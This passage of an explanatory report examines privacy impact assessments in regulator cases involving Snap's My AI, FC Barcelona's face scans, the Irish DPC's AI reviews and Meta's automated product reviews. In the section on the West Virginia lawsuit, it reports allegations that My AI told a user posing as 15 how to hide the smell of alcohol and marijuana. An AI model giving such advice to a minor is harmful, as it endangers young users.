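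Users can type anything into My AI's chat window, and Snap described the product internally as an "AI best friend". The ICO found that the chats included data about users' ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Snap also stores "memories", summaries of past conversations that My AI uses to recall facts about the user.

Children aged 13 to 17 made up about 35.5% of My AI's daily UK users between 1 March and 18 April 2023, when only subscribers had access, but about 25.5% of daily subscribers in March. In April, when Snap opened the chatbot to everyone, their share of monthly users was about 13%. Snap sometimes releases new features to subscribers first to see how they react, so in this case it tried out a new technology on an unusually young group.

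### Five versions in nine months

| Version of the DPIA | Date | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 February 2023 | Snap launched My AI for subscribers three days later |
| Second | 13 April 2023 | Snap launched it for all UK users six days later |
| Third | 19 May 2023 | The ICO formally demanded every version on the same day |
| Fourth | 26 May 2023 | Snap sent this version to the ICO on the same day |
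| Fifth | 22 November 2023 | The ICO had threatened to stop My AI in the UK about seven weeks earlier |

In March 2023, Snap asked for a meeting with the ICO and put My AI on the draft agenda. The meeting took place on 20 April, the day after the general launch. When the ICO asked informally for the DPIA, Snap declined, calling it a "live document" that it was still updating. After the ICO formally demanded it, Snap sent the fourth version, then redacted copies of the earlier three, and finally unredacted copies on 5 June. Snap explained that the redacted parts were links to internal documents, which it later said contained its detailed privacy and risk assessments.

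The ICO opened its investigation that month. On 6 October it issued a preliminary enforcement notice, which warns a company of a likely order and lets it reply first. If the order had become final, Snap would have had to stop offering My AI to UK users until it had an adequate DPIA.

### The ICO's tests

The ICO checked the versions against the four elements that Article 35(7) requires at a minimum, using its own published guidance. The guidance is not binding, but it shows how the ICO reads the law. The faults in the third column were provisional findings in the preliminary notice.

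| Required content | What the ICO looks for | Faults in the first four versions | What the fifth version added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the processing | How the company collects, uses, shares and keeps data, how much and how sensitive it is, and what the public worries about | Little on how chats fed advertising, how long Snap kept each type of data, or what sensitive data people would share | A step-by-step account of what Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft each do, with storage periods and user statistics |
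| Necessity and proportionality | Whether the processing achieves its purpose and whether other reasonable means exist | No analysis of how a chatbot changes what people disclose, compared with a search box | A comparison with search services, and the legal basis for using sensitive data |
| Risks to people | The source, likelihood and severity of harm to any of their rights, not only privacy | Nothing on advertising to teenagers, large-scale use of sensitive data, or users' poor understanding of a new technology | Seven risks with reasons for each rating, and a separate analysis for ages 13 to 17 |
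| Mitigations | The options for reducing each risk, and how far each one reduces it | No extra measures for children in the first two versions, and references to unexplained internal policies | Measures for children, and reasons for rejecting alternatives |

The ICO objected most to unexplained ratings. In early versions of its assessment, Snap filled in the risk table with single words, such as "probable" and "significant", and gave no reasons. Making every field mandatory would not have prevented this.

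The seven risks in the fifth version were that:

- My AI may give biased, harmful or misleading answers
- users may share sensitive data, which makes any leak more harmful
- someone may gain access to conversations without permission
- teenagers may share too much or rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and become isolated
- people who can't remove My AI from the top of their chat list may think it uses their data even if they never open it
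- a user's city, combined with what they type, may help someone identify them and cause them physical harm
- users may reveal data about other people

This list is much broader than the three security failures in CNIL's risk table. For users aged 13 to 17, Snap also worked through the 15 principles of the ICO's code on designing online services for children.

### A risk to teenagers, before and after

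In the first four versions, Snap put the risks to teenagers into one entry, where it stated that the other risks would be "compounded" for them. In the fifth, it split them into separate entries, one of which covers the risk that My AI shows teenagers unsuitable content, including adverts.

| | First four versions | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Users aged 13 to 17 face greater risks than other users | Users aged 13 to 17 see content that harms their safety or wellbeing |
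| Likelihood | Probable | Probable |
| Severity | Significant | Significant |
| Overall risk | High | High |
| Measures for teenagers | None in the first two versions | My AI receives the user's age group and an instruction to answer suitably; parents can see whether their child uses it |
| Residual risk | High, marked "accepted" | Medium |

Snap did not change its view of the risk before mitigation. The fifth version is better because a reader can see which harm Snap meant and challenge the measures. For example, Snap bases a user's age group on the lower of their declared age and the age it infers, so a 14-year-old who claims to be 20 may still get the safer answers. But the ICO does not report any test of whether the chatbot followed the instruction, so the drop from "high" to "medium" depends on Snap's reasoning.

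The fifth version was not fully consistent either. Snap also rated the risk from sensitive data as "probable" and "significant", but called the overall risk "medium" instead of "high", and kept it at "medium" after the mitigations. The ICO repeated these ratings without comment.

### The "high" risk that Snap called a mistake

Snap recorded a high residual risk and accepted it, which apparently triggered its duty under Article 36 to consult the regulator before launch. Snap did not, and the ICO provisionally found a second infringement.

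Snap replied that the entry was an error. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that meetings on 22 to 24 February 2023 had concluded that the risk to children was medium after mitigation, but that someone had recorded it wrongly and the team had copied the mistake into three more versions without noticing. The ICO pointed out that Snap had called its process "careful, thorough and rigorous", yet had left an error of this importance in four versions. It nevertheless accepted the explanation and found no infringement of Article 36.

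Even by Snap's own account, nobody on the team read the most important line of the DPIA closely enough to correct it in three months. Software could easily catch such a mistake by blocking anyone from accepting a high residual risk without contacting the regulator, but it could not determine whether a "medium" rating was honest.

### What the ICO left open

The ICO closed the case on 21 May 2024. Its executive director Stephen Almond called the investigation "a warning shot for industry" in the ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024). Snap paid no fine and never had to switch My AI off.

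The ICO concluded that Snap had a compliant DPIA "as of 22 November 2023", when My AI had been running for almost nine months. The decision contains no final ruling on whether Snap broke Article 35 during that time. *Snap My AI*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that the decision also leaves open whether My AI complied with other data protection rules. For example, Snap keeps typed conversations until the user deletes them or for the life of the account, so something a 13-year-old confided could still be stored when they are 30. The ICO checked that Snap had documented this practice, but not whether it was lawful.

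The ICO did not endorse Snap's conclusions either. To judge proportionality, Snap considered whether people would tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search box, and decided that they would "if anything" be more tentative. This is hard to reconcile with Snap's warning, in the same document, that teenagers may share too much. The ICO accepted that Snap had considered the question but made no finding on whether its answer was right. The ICO's published reasons do not discuss whether a less intrusive My AI, such as one without adverts or one for adults only, would have been enough.

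This approach has some legal support. In a case about South Wales Police, the High Court held that a controller must "exercise reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration". A regulator that applies this standard mainly checks whether the company thought the matter through. The experts who rated the Privy reports also judged whether the mitigation plans would work.

### Whether the product changed

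The product changed a little. One mitigation Snap had cited was a notice, shown when people first open My AI, that told them not to share confidential information. In May 2023 Snap moved that warning to a support page without recording why. It introduced a revised notice on iPhones on 18 December and on Android devices on 22 December, so the first users saw it almost four weeks after the date from which the ICO considered the DPIA compliant. The new notice also tells teenagers to ask an adult if they are unsure about an answer. By February 2024, parents could turn off My AI on their child's account. Snap also took steps to make the chatbot less useful for doing homework.

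The ICO described the measures for children as a response to its concerns, but some parts were older. Snap had told the ICO in July 2023 that it passed users' age group to OpenAI. Snap kept the core of the product, including adverts, memories and city-level location, and added voice notes at some point between the fourth and fifth versions.

Law firms drew different lessons from the case. Pinsent Masons presents it as an example of productive engagement with a regulator. Slaughter and May warns that the outcome may encourage companies to comply only once the ICO steps in, though it notes that Snap first raised My AI with the ICO itself. The warning seems fair, since Snap benefited from launching early and in the end had to do mostly what the law had required from the start.

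### Later action in the United States

On 16 January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, announced that it had referred a complaint about My AI to the Department of Justice. According to the *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the investigation began as a check on Snap's compliance with a 2014 settlement and found "reason to believe" that Snap was breaking the law or was about to. The complaint, which concerns harm to young users, is not public.

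The FTC voted 3–0 to make the announcement, with two commissioners absent. One of the two, Ferguson (2025), argued in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the complaint misread the law and conflicted with the constitutional protection of free speech. Snap also raised free speech and said the complaint contained inaccuracies and lacked concrete evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users* (2025).

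Ferguson soon became the FTC's chair. In September 2025 another commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, said, "We don't know what has happened to that complaint", according to Newsio's *FTC commissioner questions status of Snap AI chatbot complaint* (2025). The Department of Justice did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and Snap declined to comment.

Two states have gone to court instead. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Snapchat For Unleashing Experimental AI Technology On Young Users* (2025) announced a lawsuit accusing Snap of releasing My AI without proper testing and failing to disclose OpenAI's role clearly. Deseret News (2025) later reported from the unredacted complaint that senior engineering managers at Snap had called the tool "reckless" because it had not been tested enough. If that is true, it supports the doubts that participants in the Privy trial had about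 leadership. Snap responded that Utah was using the lawsuit to get around a court ruling against the state's social media law, according to East Idaho News' *Utah sues Snapchat, claiming its features keep kids addicted*.

West Virginia sued Snap on 5 November 2026. Its attorney general said that Snap had "rushed" My AI to launch, according to The Intelligencer's *W.Va. Sues Snapchat Over Child Safety Deceptions* (2026). The complaint cites *Washington Post* tests in which My AI gave a user who claimed to be 15 advice on hiding the smell of alcohol and marijuana. It also alleges that Snap said in its privacy policy that it did not share private communications with service providers, while sending children's chats to OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations. But the ICO's decision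 confirms that Snap shares chats with both companies, so the dispute is mainly about what Snap told its users.

Both states also claim that My AI can use a child's location in Ghost Mode, the setting that hides their location from friends. In the fifth DPIA, Snap stated that it uses only the city or region, and only if the user has let the app access their location. Both accounts could be true, because Ghost Mode and the app's location permission are separate settings. A teenager who turned on Ghost Mode could easily think it also hid their location from the chatbot, and the published decision does not mention this possible misunderstanding.

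## FC Barcelona's fine and the Irish regulator's review of AI products

Snap paid no fine after it rewrote its DPIA, but Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, fined the football club FC Barcelona €500,000. The club had to defend the assessment it wrote before launch, which covered 17 risks and rated 14 of them low and three negligible. The decision dates from 18 December 2025, according to IUSPORT's legal commentary *El ilícito uso de la biometría para el censo del FC Barcelona*.

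### A face scan to update a membership list

On 21 March 2023 the club began asking its roughly 143,000 members to renew their details, which it said its statutes required. It emailed them a link to an online process, which PPC Land's *Spain fines FC Barcelona €500,000 for failing biometric data protection assessment* describes. Members logged in with a personal code, scanned an identity document, took a selfie, recorded their voice for five seconds and filled in a form. During the selfie they had to move their head as on-screen arrows directed, to prevent anyone from using a photograph instead.

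Software from Veridas, a Spanish company, then converted the selfie and the photo on the identity document into biometric vectors, which are sets of numbers that describe a face. It compared the two vectors. Another company, SIA, kept the encrypted vectors for seven days and then deleted them automatically.

Members could also agree to a voice profile. Of the 96,343 people who finished the process online, 72,187 (75%) agreed, compared with 160 of 12,249 (about 1%) at the club's offices. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap is so wide that the online process itself probably influenced people's choices.

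The first complaint reached the AEPD on 21 April. The member who filed it had expected an ordinary selfie and objected that the club had not asked for explicit consent to capture biometric data. The member also said it was impossible to finish the process without the face scan. The club suspended the scan after this complaint, and two more people complained that year.

### How the club graded itself

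The club used a structured method. It checked the processing against regulators' lists of what does and does not need a DPIA, considered whether the processing involved large-scale systematic monitoring, and then completed a questionnaire about purposes, technologies, data transfers and outside suppliers. It concluded that the face comparison "does not present significant risks".

The AEPD found that the resulting document, which had no title, did not meet the requirements of Article 35(7). The first problem was that it listed "name, surname, ID number, member number, image (photograph)" but not the biometric data that the software extracted from the selfie and the identity document. This omission probably made the later ratings look more reasonable than they were, since many people already have photos of themselves online. Facial recognition data is more sensitive than a photo because a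 member cannot change their face if the data is stolen, as they could a password.

The club must have known about the vectors, because its contract with Veridas and its own internal records mentioned them, but it left them out of its impact assessment.

The AEPD also called the club's proportionality analysis circular. The club had taken the face comparison as given and then asked whether the processing was proportionate, without considering whether another method would work. Some members had proved their identity in person, so an alternative existed.

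A real necessity test would first have established what the face comparison added. Members had already logged in with a personal code and scanned their identity document, so the selfie mainly showed that the person holding the document was its owner. That helps prevent impersonation, which was one of the club's aims, according to IUSPORT. The club could have asked how often people impersonated members and whether a video call would stop them. It might still have had a good case for offering the scan to members who lived far away, but not for making it the only way to finish the process online.

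Third, the AEPD considered the ratings too low for data this sensitive. Some may have been fair, because encryption and deletion after seven days make a harmful leak less likely, but encryption doesn't help a member who feels forced to provide a face scan.

### What a low first rating removes

Rijo (2026) explains in *DPIA* that Europe's 1995 data protection law required organisations to notify regulators of most processing and regulators to check risky processing in advance. The GDPR replaced this with self-assessment, so an organisation that rates its own risk as low also does not have to consult the regulator before launch.

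The first rating of a risk can determine the rest of the assessment. As a hypothetical example, suppose the club scored likelihood and severity from 1 to 4, multiplied them, and required a mitigation for any score of 6 or more. One risk is that members provide a face scan only because they see no other way to keep their membership.

| | Careless first rating | Careful first rating |
|---|---|---|
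| Likelihood | 2: "most members will not mind" | 4: nobody can finish online without the scan |
| Severity | 2 | 2 |
| Initial score | 4 | 8 |
| Mitigation | None required | Offer other ways to prove identity on the first screen |
| Residual score | 4 | 2 |

Both assessments end with a low score, so a manager who reads only the last row would approve either one, even though only the careful rating led to a change in the process. The mistake is also hard to catch later, because the other assessment produced no mitigation that could visibly fail. In FC Barcelona's case, it came to light only after a member complained.

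A form that records the risk before and after the mitigations, like the Catalan template but unlike CNIL's, would help a reviewer see how the mitigations change the risk.

### The club's defence and the fine

The club argued that, under the AEPD's guidance when it designed the process, the strict rules on sensitive data in Article 9 of the GDPR did not apply to face data used only to confirm that people were who they claimed to be. It said the authority could not apply a later change of view retroactively.

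The AEPD dropped the Article 9 charge but kept the Article 35 charge. It held that the duty to assess high-risk processing did not depend on whether Article 9 required consent. Companies that build AI products often have to write an assessment while the legal status of a technique is unsettled, so the assessment has to cover the harm the technique could cause as well as its current legal category.

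The fine was 5% of the €10 million maximum that applied, or about €4 for each of the 124,864 members who updated their records. The AEPD treated the fault as negligent, not intentional, and took into account that the club is a non-profit body, had itself suspended the scan and had cooperated. PPC Land did not report an appeal when the AEPD published the decision on 4 March 2026.

The AEPD imposed a much larger fine, €10,043,002, on AENA, which runs Spain's airports, for a similar fault. AENA used face recognition to let passengers through airport checkpoints, and its DPIA did not show that the processing was necessary and proportionate. The AEPD also suspended the system until AENA completed a proper DPIA, according to the law firm CMS.

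AENA contested the fine, saying that passengers had given informed and voluntary consent and that the data had never been at risk (Spain in English, 2025). Even if both points are true, they don't explain why an airport needs facial recognition when staff can check a boarding pass and a passport.

In these cases the authority acted after the systems were in use. In February 2026 it acted earlier, formally warning Tools for Humanity about its plans to scan people's irises in Spain. That warning also concerned the quality of the DPIA.

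### A regulator that reads assessments before launch

Ireland's Data Protection Commission tries to find such faults while a company can still change the design. It is the lead EU regulator for many large technology companies because they have their European headquarters there. In September 2026 it published a review of its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025.

The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the regulator's review of AI products as a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". Companies take part voluntarily, before they start processing anyone's data, and the review is separate from formal investigations. The regulator reads a company's plans and risk assessments and can recommend changes before the product reaches the European market.

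Over the five years, the regulator dealt with companies on about 180 AI products and services, and read thousands of pages of briefings, risk assessments and other documents. The companies included Apple, Deepseek, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. The products included LLMs, AI agents, face recognition, age-checking systems and recommender systems, which choose what each user sees.

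The number of AI cases rose significantly over the period, partly because of generative AI. *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* (Linkomies) covers a talk by Cathal Ryan, the deputy commissioner responsible for supervision. AI accounted for 25% of the regulator's contacts with companies, and generative AI for 79% of those, or about a fifth of all its company contacts.

Most of the AI cases ended with recommendations. The Data Protection Commission (2026) reports that it secured significant improvements in companies' transparency, data minimisation, protection of children and legal basis for using data. The detailed observations in its review also cover the right to object and automated decisions. The next table applies these six subjects to a social network's invented plan to train a chatbot on its users' posts.

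| Subject | A question the company would have to answer |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | Why may it use the posts without asking for consent? |
| Transparency | Will a user who has never tried the chatbot learn that it trained on their posts? |
| Right to object | Can users refuse before training starts, since removing their posts from a trained model is hard? |
| Data minimisation | Does it need every post since 2010, or would a sample do? |
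| Children | How will it exclude posts by users under 18, including those who lied about their age? |
| Automated decisions | Will the model help decide whose account to close? |

Legal basis takes up seven of the roughly 19 pages of observations, more than any other topic. Companies that train AI often rely on "legitimate interests", a basis in the GDPR that doesn't require consent. To use it, a company writes a legitimate interests assessment, in which it names the interest, shows that the processing is necessary for it, and weighs it against the interests and rights of the people affected, with particular care if they are children.

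This assessment has the same weakness as the club's DPIA, because the company does the weighing itself. If a social network starts by assuming it needs to train on all posts, its assessment and its DPIA could both repeat the circular argument that the AEPD criticised.

Most of these subjects also fall in the part of CNIL's form that has no risk ratings, so a team that concentrated on the risk table would spend its time on subjects other than those the Irish regulator discusses most often. Using an LLM might not correct this, since the models in PIA-Bench also tended to miss risks about people's rights over their data.

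The Irish regulator's evidence that its reviews work comes from its own account of them. That account shows that companies made changes after the regulator commented, but not how many would have made the same changes anyway. Because the scheme is voluntary, it may also attract the companies most willing to listen. Still, a regulator that reads an assessment before launch doesn't have to wait for a complaint, whereas the AEPD waited for one in the FC Barcelona case.

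### Two products that launched later

In June 2023 Google told the Irish regulator that it intended to release its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, in the EU that same week. The regulator said publicly that it had received no detailed briefing and had not seen a DPIA. Google postponed the launch by about a month. Before the launch, it gave users more information and changed the controls over their data. It also agreed to report back to the regulator after three months.

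Meta's delay was longer. In June 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, it paused a plan to train its AI models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. It started the training in May 2025, after changes that included clearer notices, a simpler objection form, and filters on the training data.

Both delays benefited people. Someone who wanted to keep old Facebook posts out of Meta's models had more time and an easier way to do it. But the companies mostly made changes around the products rather than to the products themselves. Google still released the chatbot, and Meta still trained on the posts of everyone who did not object. Snap's changes to My AI were similar.

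### What a better questionnaire could fix

The easiest fault to prevent in an assessment is leaving out a type of data. Many forms ask for "categories of data", and "photograph" is a true but inadequate answer. It would be better to ask "What does the software calculate from each photo or recording?" A tool could also compare the form with the supplier's contract and point out that biometric vectors appear only in the contract. LLMs might be good at this because it means answering a fixed question about a text.

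Low ratings are harder to prevent, but a form could discourage them by starting biometric data at a high severity and requiring a written reason for any lower rating. A team could still get a low total by rating the likelihood low, so someone who gains nothing from the launch should also rate the risks, without seeing the team's scores. If the two ratings differ widely, discussing why would probably be more useful than either number. The extra work is modest for a list of 17 risks.

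A better form can only partly fix a circular necessity test. The Catalan template asks about less intrusive methods at the start, but a team that has already bought face-matching software will be tempted to tick "no". The question would be harder to answer carelessly if the form required the team to name two alternatives, with the cost of each and the reason for rejecting it, before describing its preferred design.

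| Fault | Example | Would a better questionnaire help? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing type of data | FC Barcelona's list had no biometric data | Yes, with a specific question and a check against contracts |
| Ratings without reasons | Snap's one-word entries | Mostly, though a team can invent reasons |
| Ratings that are too low | FC Barcelona's 17 low or negligible risks | Partly, if an independent person also rates the risks |
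| Necessity taken for granted | FC Barcelona and AENA | Partly, if the team has to name alternatives first |
| Regulator contacted too late | Bard | No, because the company sets the launch date |

An organisation's willingness to change the product probably matters more than the wording of the form. FC Barcelona stopped its face scan after one complaint, which suggests that the club could manage without the scan and that a sharper question in 2022 might have been enough to stop it. AENA, by contrast, said after its fine that it wanted to resume biometric boarding "as soon as possible". With a new questionnaire, AENA would probably write a better-argued DPIA for the same system.

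## Meta's move to automated product reviews

Since 2020, the FTC has required Meta to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch. According to Meta's *Privacy progress update*, the company reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. In 2025 it began to automate most of these reviews.

### What the FTC order requires

In 2019 the US government accused Facebook, as Meta was then called, of violating a 2012 FTC order. The complaint alleged that Facebook had misled users about how much control they had over their data and what outside companies could see, and had not run an adequate privacy programme. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept stricter rules, and a judge approved the settlement in April 2020.

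Under the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), Meta must assess the risks of each new or modified product, the safeguards against them, and whether users get enough notice. It must then record whether it approved the product, approved it with conditions or rejected it. If the product presents a "material risk", Meta must also write a longer report, a Privacy Review Statement. The order's examples of material risk include completely new products, products for minors, and products that use health, financial or biometric data. The statement covers:

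- what data Meta will collect, and how it will use, keep and share them
- how Meta will inform users and, where relevant, get their consent
- the risks to the data
- the existing safeguards, and whether the product needs new ones
- other known safeguards that Meta decided not to use, such as collecting less data, and the reason for rejecting each one

The last item is close to the GDPR's necessity test. FC Barcelona would have struggled to complete the item without mentioning that members could prove their identity in person.

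Several people outside the product team check the reviews. Each quarter, Meta's chief executive and an independent assessor receive a summary, all the Privacy Review Statements and a list of every review decision. At 1,800 reviews a month, the list would have about 5,400 entries. Meta chooses the assessor, but the FTC must approve the choice. Every two years, the assessor reports on whether the whole programme works, and may not rely mainly on what Meta's managers say. A committee of independent directors meets the assessor at least quarterly, partly without management present.

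The order's rules on privacy reviews do not require a person to conduct them, and Meta must adjust its programme when more efficient ways to control risks appear. But Bloomberg Government's *AI Automation for Privacy Compliance Brings Set of Risks* (2025) reports that there is little precedent for how regulators treat automated tools at a company under this kind of order.

### From reviewers to a questionnaire

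Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, according to internal documents obtained by the US broadcaster NPR. Until then, people had done almost all of the assessments, and a product could not reach billions of users until reviewers approved it.

Under the plan, the product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" that lists the risk areas and the requirements for dealing with them. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, for example when the risks are new or the team wants more feedback, but the team decides whether to request a review.

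Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that it audits the automated ones, but the documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. The FTC order lists products for minors as an example of material risk, so it would be hard to call a review of one low-risk. Decisions for users in the European Union would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

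Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account in an interview with IAPP. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. According to Sherman, people write the rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, and software applies them. People handle anything the software flags or the rules do not cover. He confirmed that the process includes a questionnaire and an instant decision.

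The two accounts are compatible if people write the rules and AI decides which ones apply. Suppose an Instagram team plans a feature that guesses users' moods from the songs they add to their posts to recommend videos. If the questionnaire asks whether the feature collects new data, the team can honestly answer "no". The system then returns the usual rule on deleting data, which the team already meets. A person wrote that rule, but nobody has asked whether Instagram should guess who is depressed.

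Meta gave a fuller account the following year in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026). Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, wrote that AI now fills in key documents before a review, and that it scans product proposals and suggests mitigations while engineers are still writing the code.

| | Before 2025 | The plan NPR reported in 2025 | Meta's account in 2026 |
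|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the information | Experts gather it and fill in forms | The product team answers a questionnaire | AI fills in key documents |
| Who identifies the risks | Human reviewers | An AI-driven system, in most cases | AI does a first pass in most cases |
| When a person looks | Before every launch | When risks are new or the team asks | Experts check for accuracy and focus on new and serious problems |

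It is unclear whether experts now check every automated result or only a sample. Protti described the aim as a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default", which suggests that they check only a sample.

According to the progress update, Meta has hundreds of reusable requirements, and senior experts decide on new products that these may not cover, including some AI features. Meta then turns those decisions into new requirements. If the experts barred the mood feature for users under 18, for example, later features of the same kind would automatically get that rule. This is more consistent than relying on what each reviewer remembers, but a mistaken rule would also apply to every later product it covers.

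Meta has also built some requirements into its software. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes controls that apply when a program tries to access data. Controls like these could address an old complaint about PIAs, that nobody checks whether the team made the promised changes. They can enforce only the requirements that the review has identified, so the mood feature would pass.

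### Job cuts and the outside assessor

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, more than 100 of them according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. The article quoted a memo in which Protti told staff that Meta was moving from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent and automated process. Meta would not tell Bloomberg how many people it had laid off or how many still worked on privacy compliance. A spokesperson said the changes reflected "the maturity of our program".

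The public has little independent evidence about that maturity. The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment under the order, covering the six months from 25 October 2020. It found significant "gaps and weaknesses" in a programme that was otherwise "appropriately comprehensive", according to the report, which the regulatory news service MLex obtained (Swift, 2021). The published version is heavily redacted. According to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, Meta said that the FTC had decided on the redactions, with input from Meta and the assessor, to protect confidential business information.

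Meta (2024) responded to the FTC's further allegations in an 847-page filing. Meta wrote in the headings that it had addressed all of the assessor's 2021 findings and that the 2023 assessment affirmed the programme's design, but it blacked out the text beneath those headings in the public version. Neither assessment covers the automated reviews, which Meta rolled out in April and May 2025. Under the order's timetable, the assessor's current two-year period runs from about April 2025 to April 2027, and the report is due within 60 days of its end. The first assessment of a full period with automated reviews should therefore reach the FTC around June 2027, and the public may again see only parts of it.

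Meta and the FTC are also fighting over the order. In 2023 the FTC proposed that Meta should not launch any new product until an assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no weaknesses. An appeals court later allowed Meta to challenge the proposal, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. In November 2026 a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge in Washington that the court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, as Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports. The FTC could stop launches over a flaw in the automated reviews if it wins, but would have to persuade the judge first if Meta does.

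A newer settlement, which Meta reached in August 2026 over the safety of minors, is more open because it requires an independent auditor to publish summaries of its findings (Protiviti, 2026). The settlement covers age checks, usage limits and parental controls, not privacy reviews in general.

### Error rates for code and posts, but not for reviews

Meta does not seem to have published an error rate for its automated product reviews, although it has published comparable figures for other kinds of review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) describes RADAR, which reviews changes to Meta's software and approves low-risk ones. RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 of them into use. Compared with other changes, those RADAR reviewed were later reversed a third as often and caused failures in running products a fiftieth as often.

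Those figures are weaker evidence for automated review than they seem, because RADAR selects changes that already look safe. Such changes would probably cause fewer failures than others even if nobody reviewed them. The same problem would affect any comparison between Meta's automated "low-risk" decisions and the hard cases it leaves to people.

Meta also says that its newest AI systems for moderating posts make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Employees told the *Guardian* that the systems often miss nuance and wrongly remove posts (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both claims could be true, since the systems could do better on average but poorly in languages other than English, which staff named as a weak point.

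Privacy errors are harder to count than software failures because a product that misuses data can still run normally. Meta could estimate an error rate by having experts review a random sample of automated decisions without seeing the system's answers. Suppose it automates 90% of 1,800 monthly reviews, or 1,620, and the experts find that 9 of 300 sampled decisions missed a serious risk. The estimated error rate would be 3%, or about 49 flawed decisions a month. The audits Meta mentions may already produce such a figure, and the assessor could ask for it.

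### The case for automation

Norman Sadeh, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who has long worked on automated compliance tools, makes a broad version of this case in *No Privacy without AI*, a 2026 column in *Communications of the ACM*. He argues that people cannot understand, monitor or manage today's data practices without AI's help. His evidence comes from two decades of studying how people struggle to manage their own privacy on websites, phones and other devices. It does not directly concern company reviewers, though a reviewer who has to trace data through hundreds of connected systems faces a similar problem.

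Other people who have worked at large companies agree that the workload is a problem. Keith Enright, Google's former chief privacy officer, told Bloomberg that privacy resources had not kept up with the volume and speed of business. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that people "can only do so much in a period of time", but added that automated systems need human checks. RADAR's figures support their view of the workload. Over one year, code changes per developer at Meta rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, while the share that got a timely review fell.

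But the number of reviews alone is not proof that people cannot do them. If each of the 1,800 monthly reviews took 20 hours, Meta would need about 225 full-time reviewers, or 0.3% of its 75,945 employees in June 2025. The 20 hours is a guess, and some reviews surely take much longer, but automation still looks more like a choice about cost and speed than a necessity. The better argument for automation is that AI can check things people rarely would, such as every code change made after the review.

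The old process was not a reliable standard either. People were doing the reviews when Protiviti found its gaps and weaknesses.

### The case against

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges its product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Krieger supported some automation but thought too much would lower the quality of reviews.

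Good evidence supports the first part of his argument, including the interviews by Lee and colleagues and FC Barcelona's omission of biometric data. A questionnaire can remind an engineer of easily overlooked risks, but it cannot make the engineer want to report them. Under the 2025 plan, the same engineer also decides whether to call in a reviewer.

If AI reads the code and fills in the form, as Meta now describes, the result depends less on what the team remembers or admits. The AI could detect that the mood feature stores a guess about each user, even if the team never mentions it. But the team still has to correct the AI's mistakes, and some Privy users worried that people would accept whatever an LLM suggested.

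Reusable requirements come from past decisions, so they fit novel products poorly. Meta sensibly sends such products to senior experts, but someone first has to recognise that a product is new. The mood feature uses old data, an existing app and a familiar recommendation system, so it might not look new to anyone. Zheng and colleagues' results also suggest caution about leaving that judgement to an LLM, although Meta can use much stronger models than they tested.

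No public evidence shows whether Meta's reviews have become better or worse since 2025. Critics predicted more harm, and Protti wrote that the results were "clear", but neither side has compared similar products reviewed with and without automation.

### How other companies use AI in reviews

The vendors that Bloomberg interviewed described tools with a more definite role for people. DataGrail, whose clients include the betting company FanDuel, generates a PIA automatically, and a person then approves it. Transcend's tool researches which laws apply to a product and compares them with the client's own rules. For clients under regulators' orders, Transcend also programs the tool with their internal guidelines. Its co-founder Ben Brook said that a poor system "will just produce garbage" but a well-built one can match or beat people at privacy reviews, though he gave no figures to support this.

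The most visible difference from Meta's 2025 plan is that a person approves each of DataGrail's assessments, while most of Meta's product teams would get a decision without a person's approval. This difference matters only if the reviewer has time to disagree. Someone who has to approve 40 generated assessments in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each.
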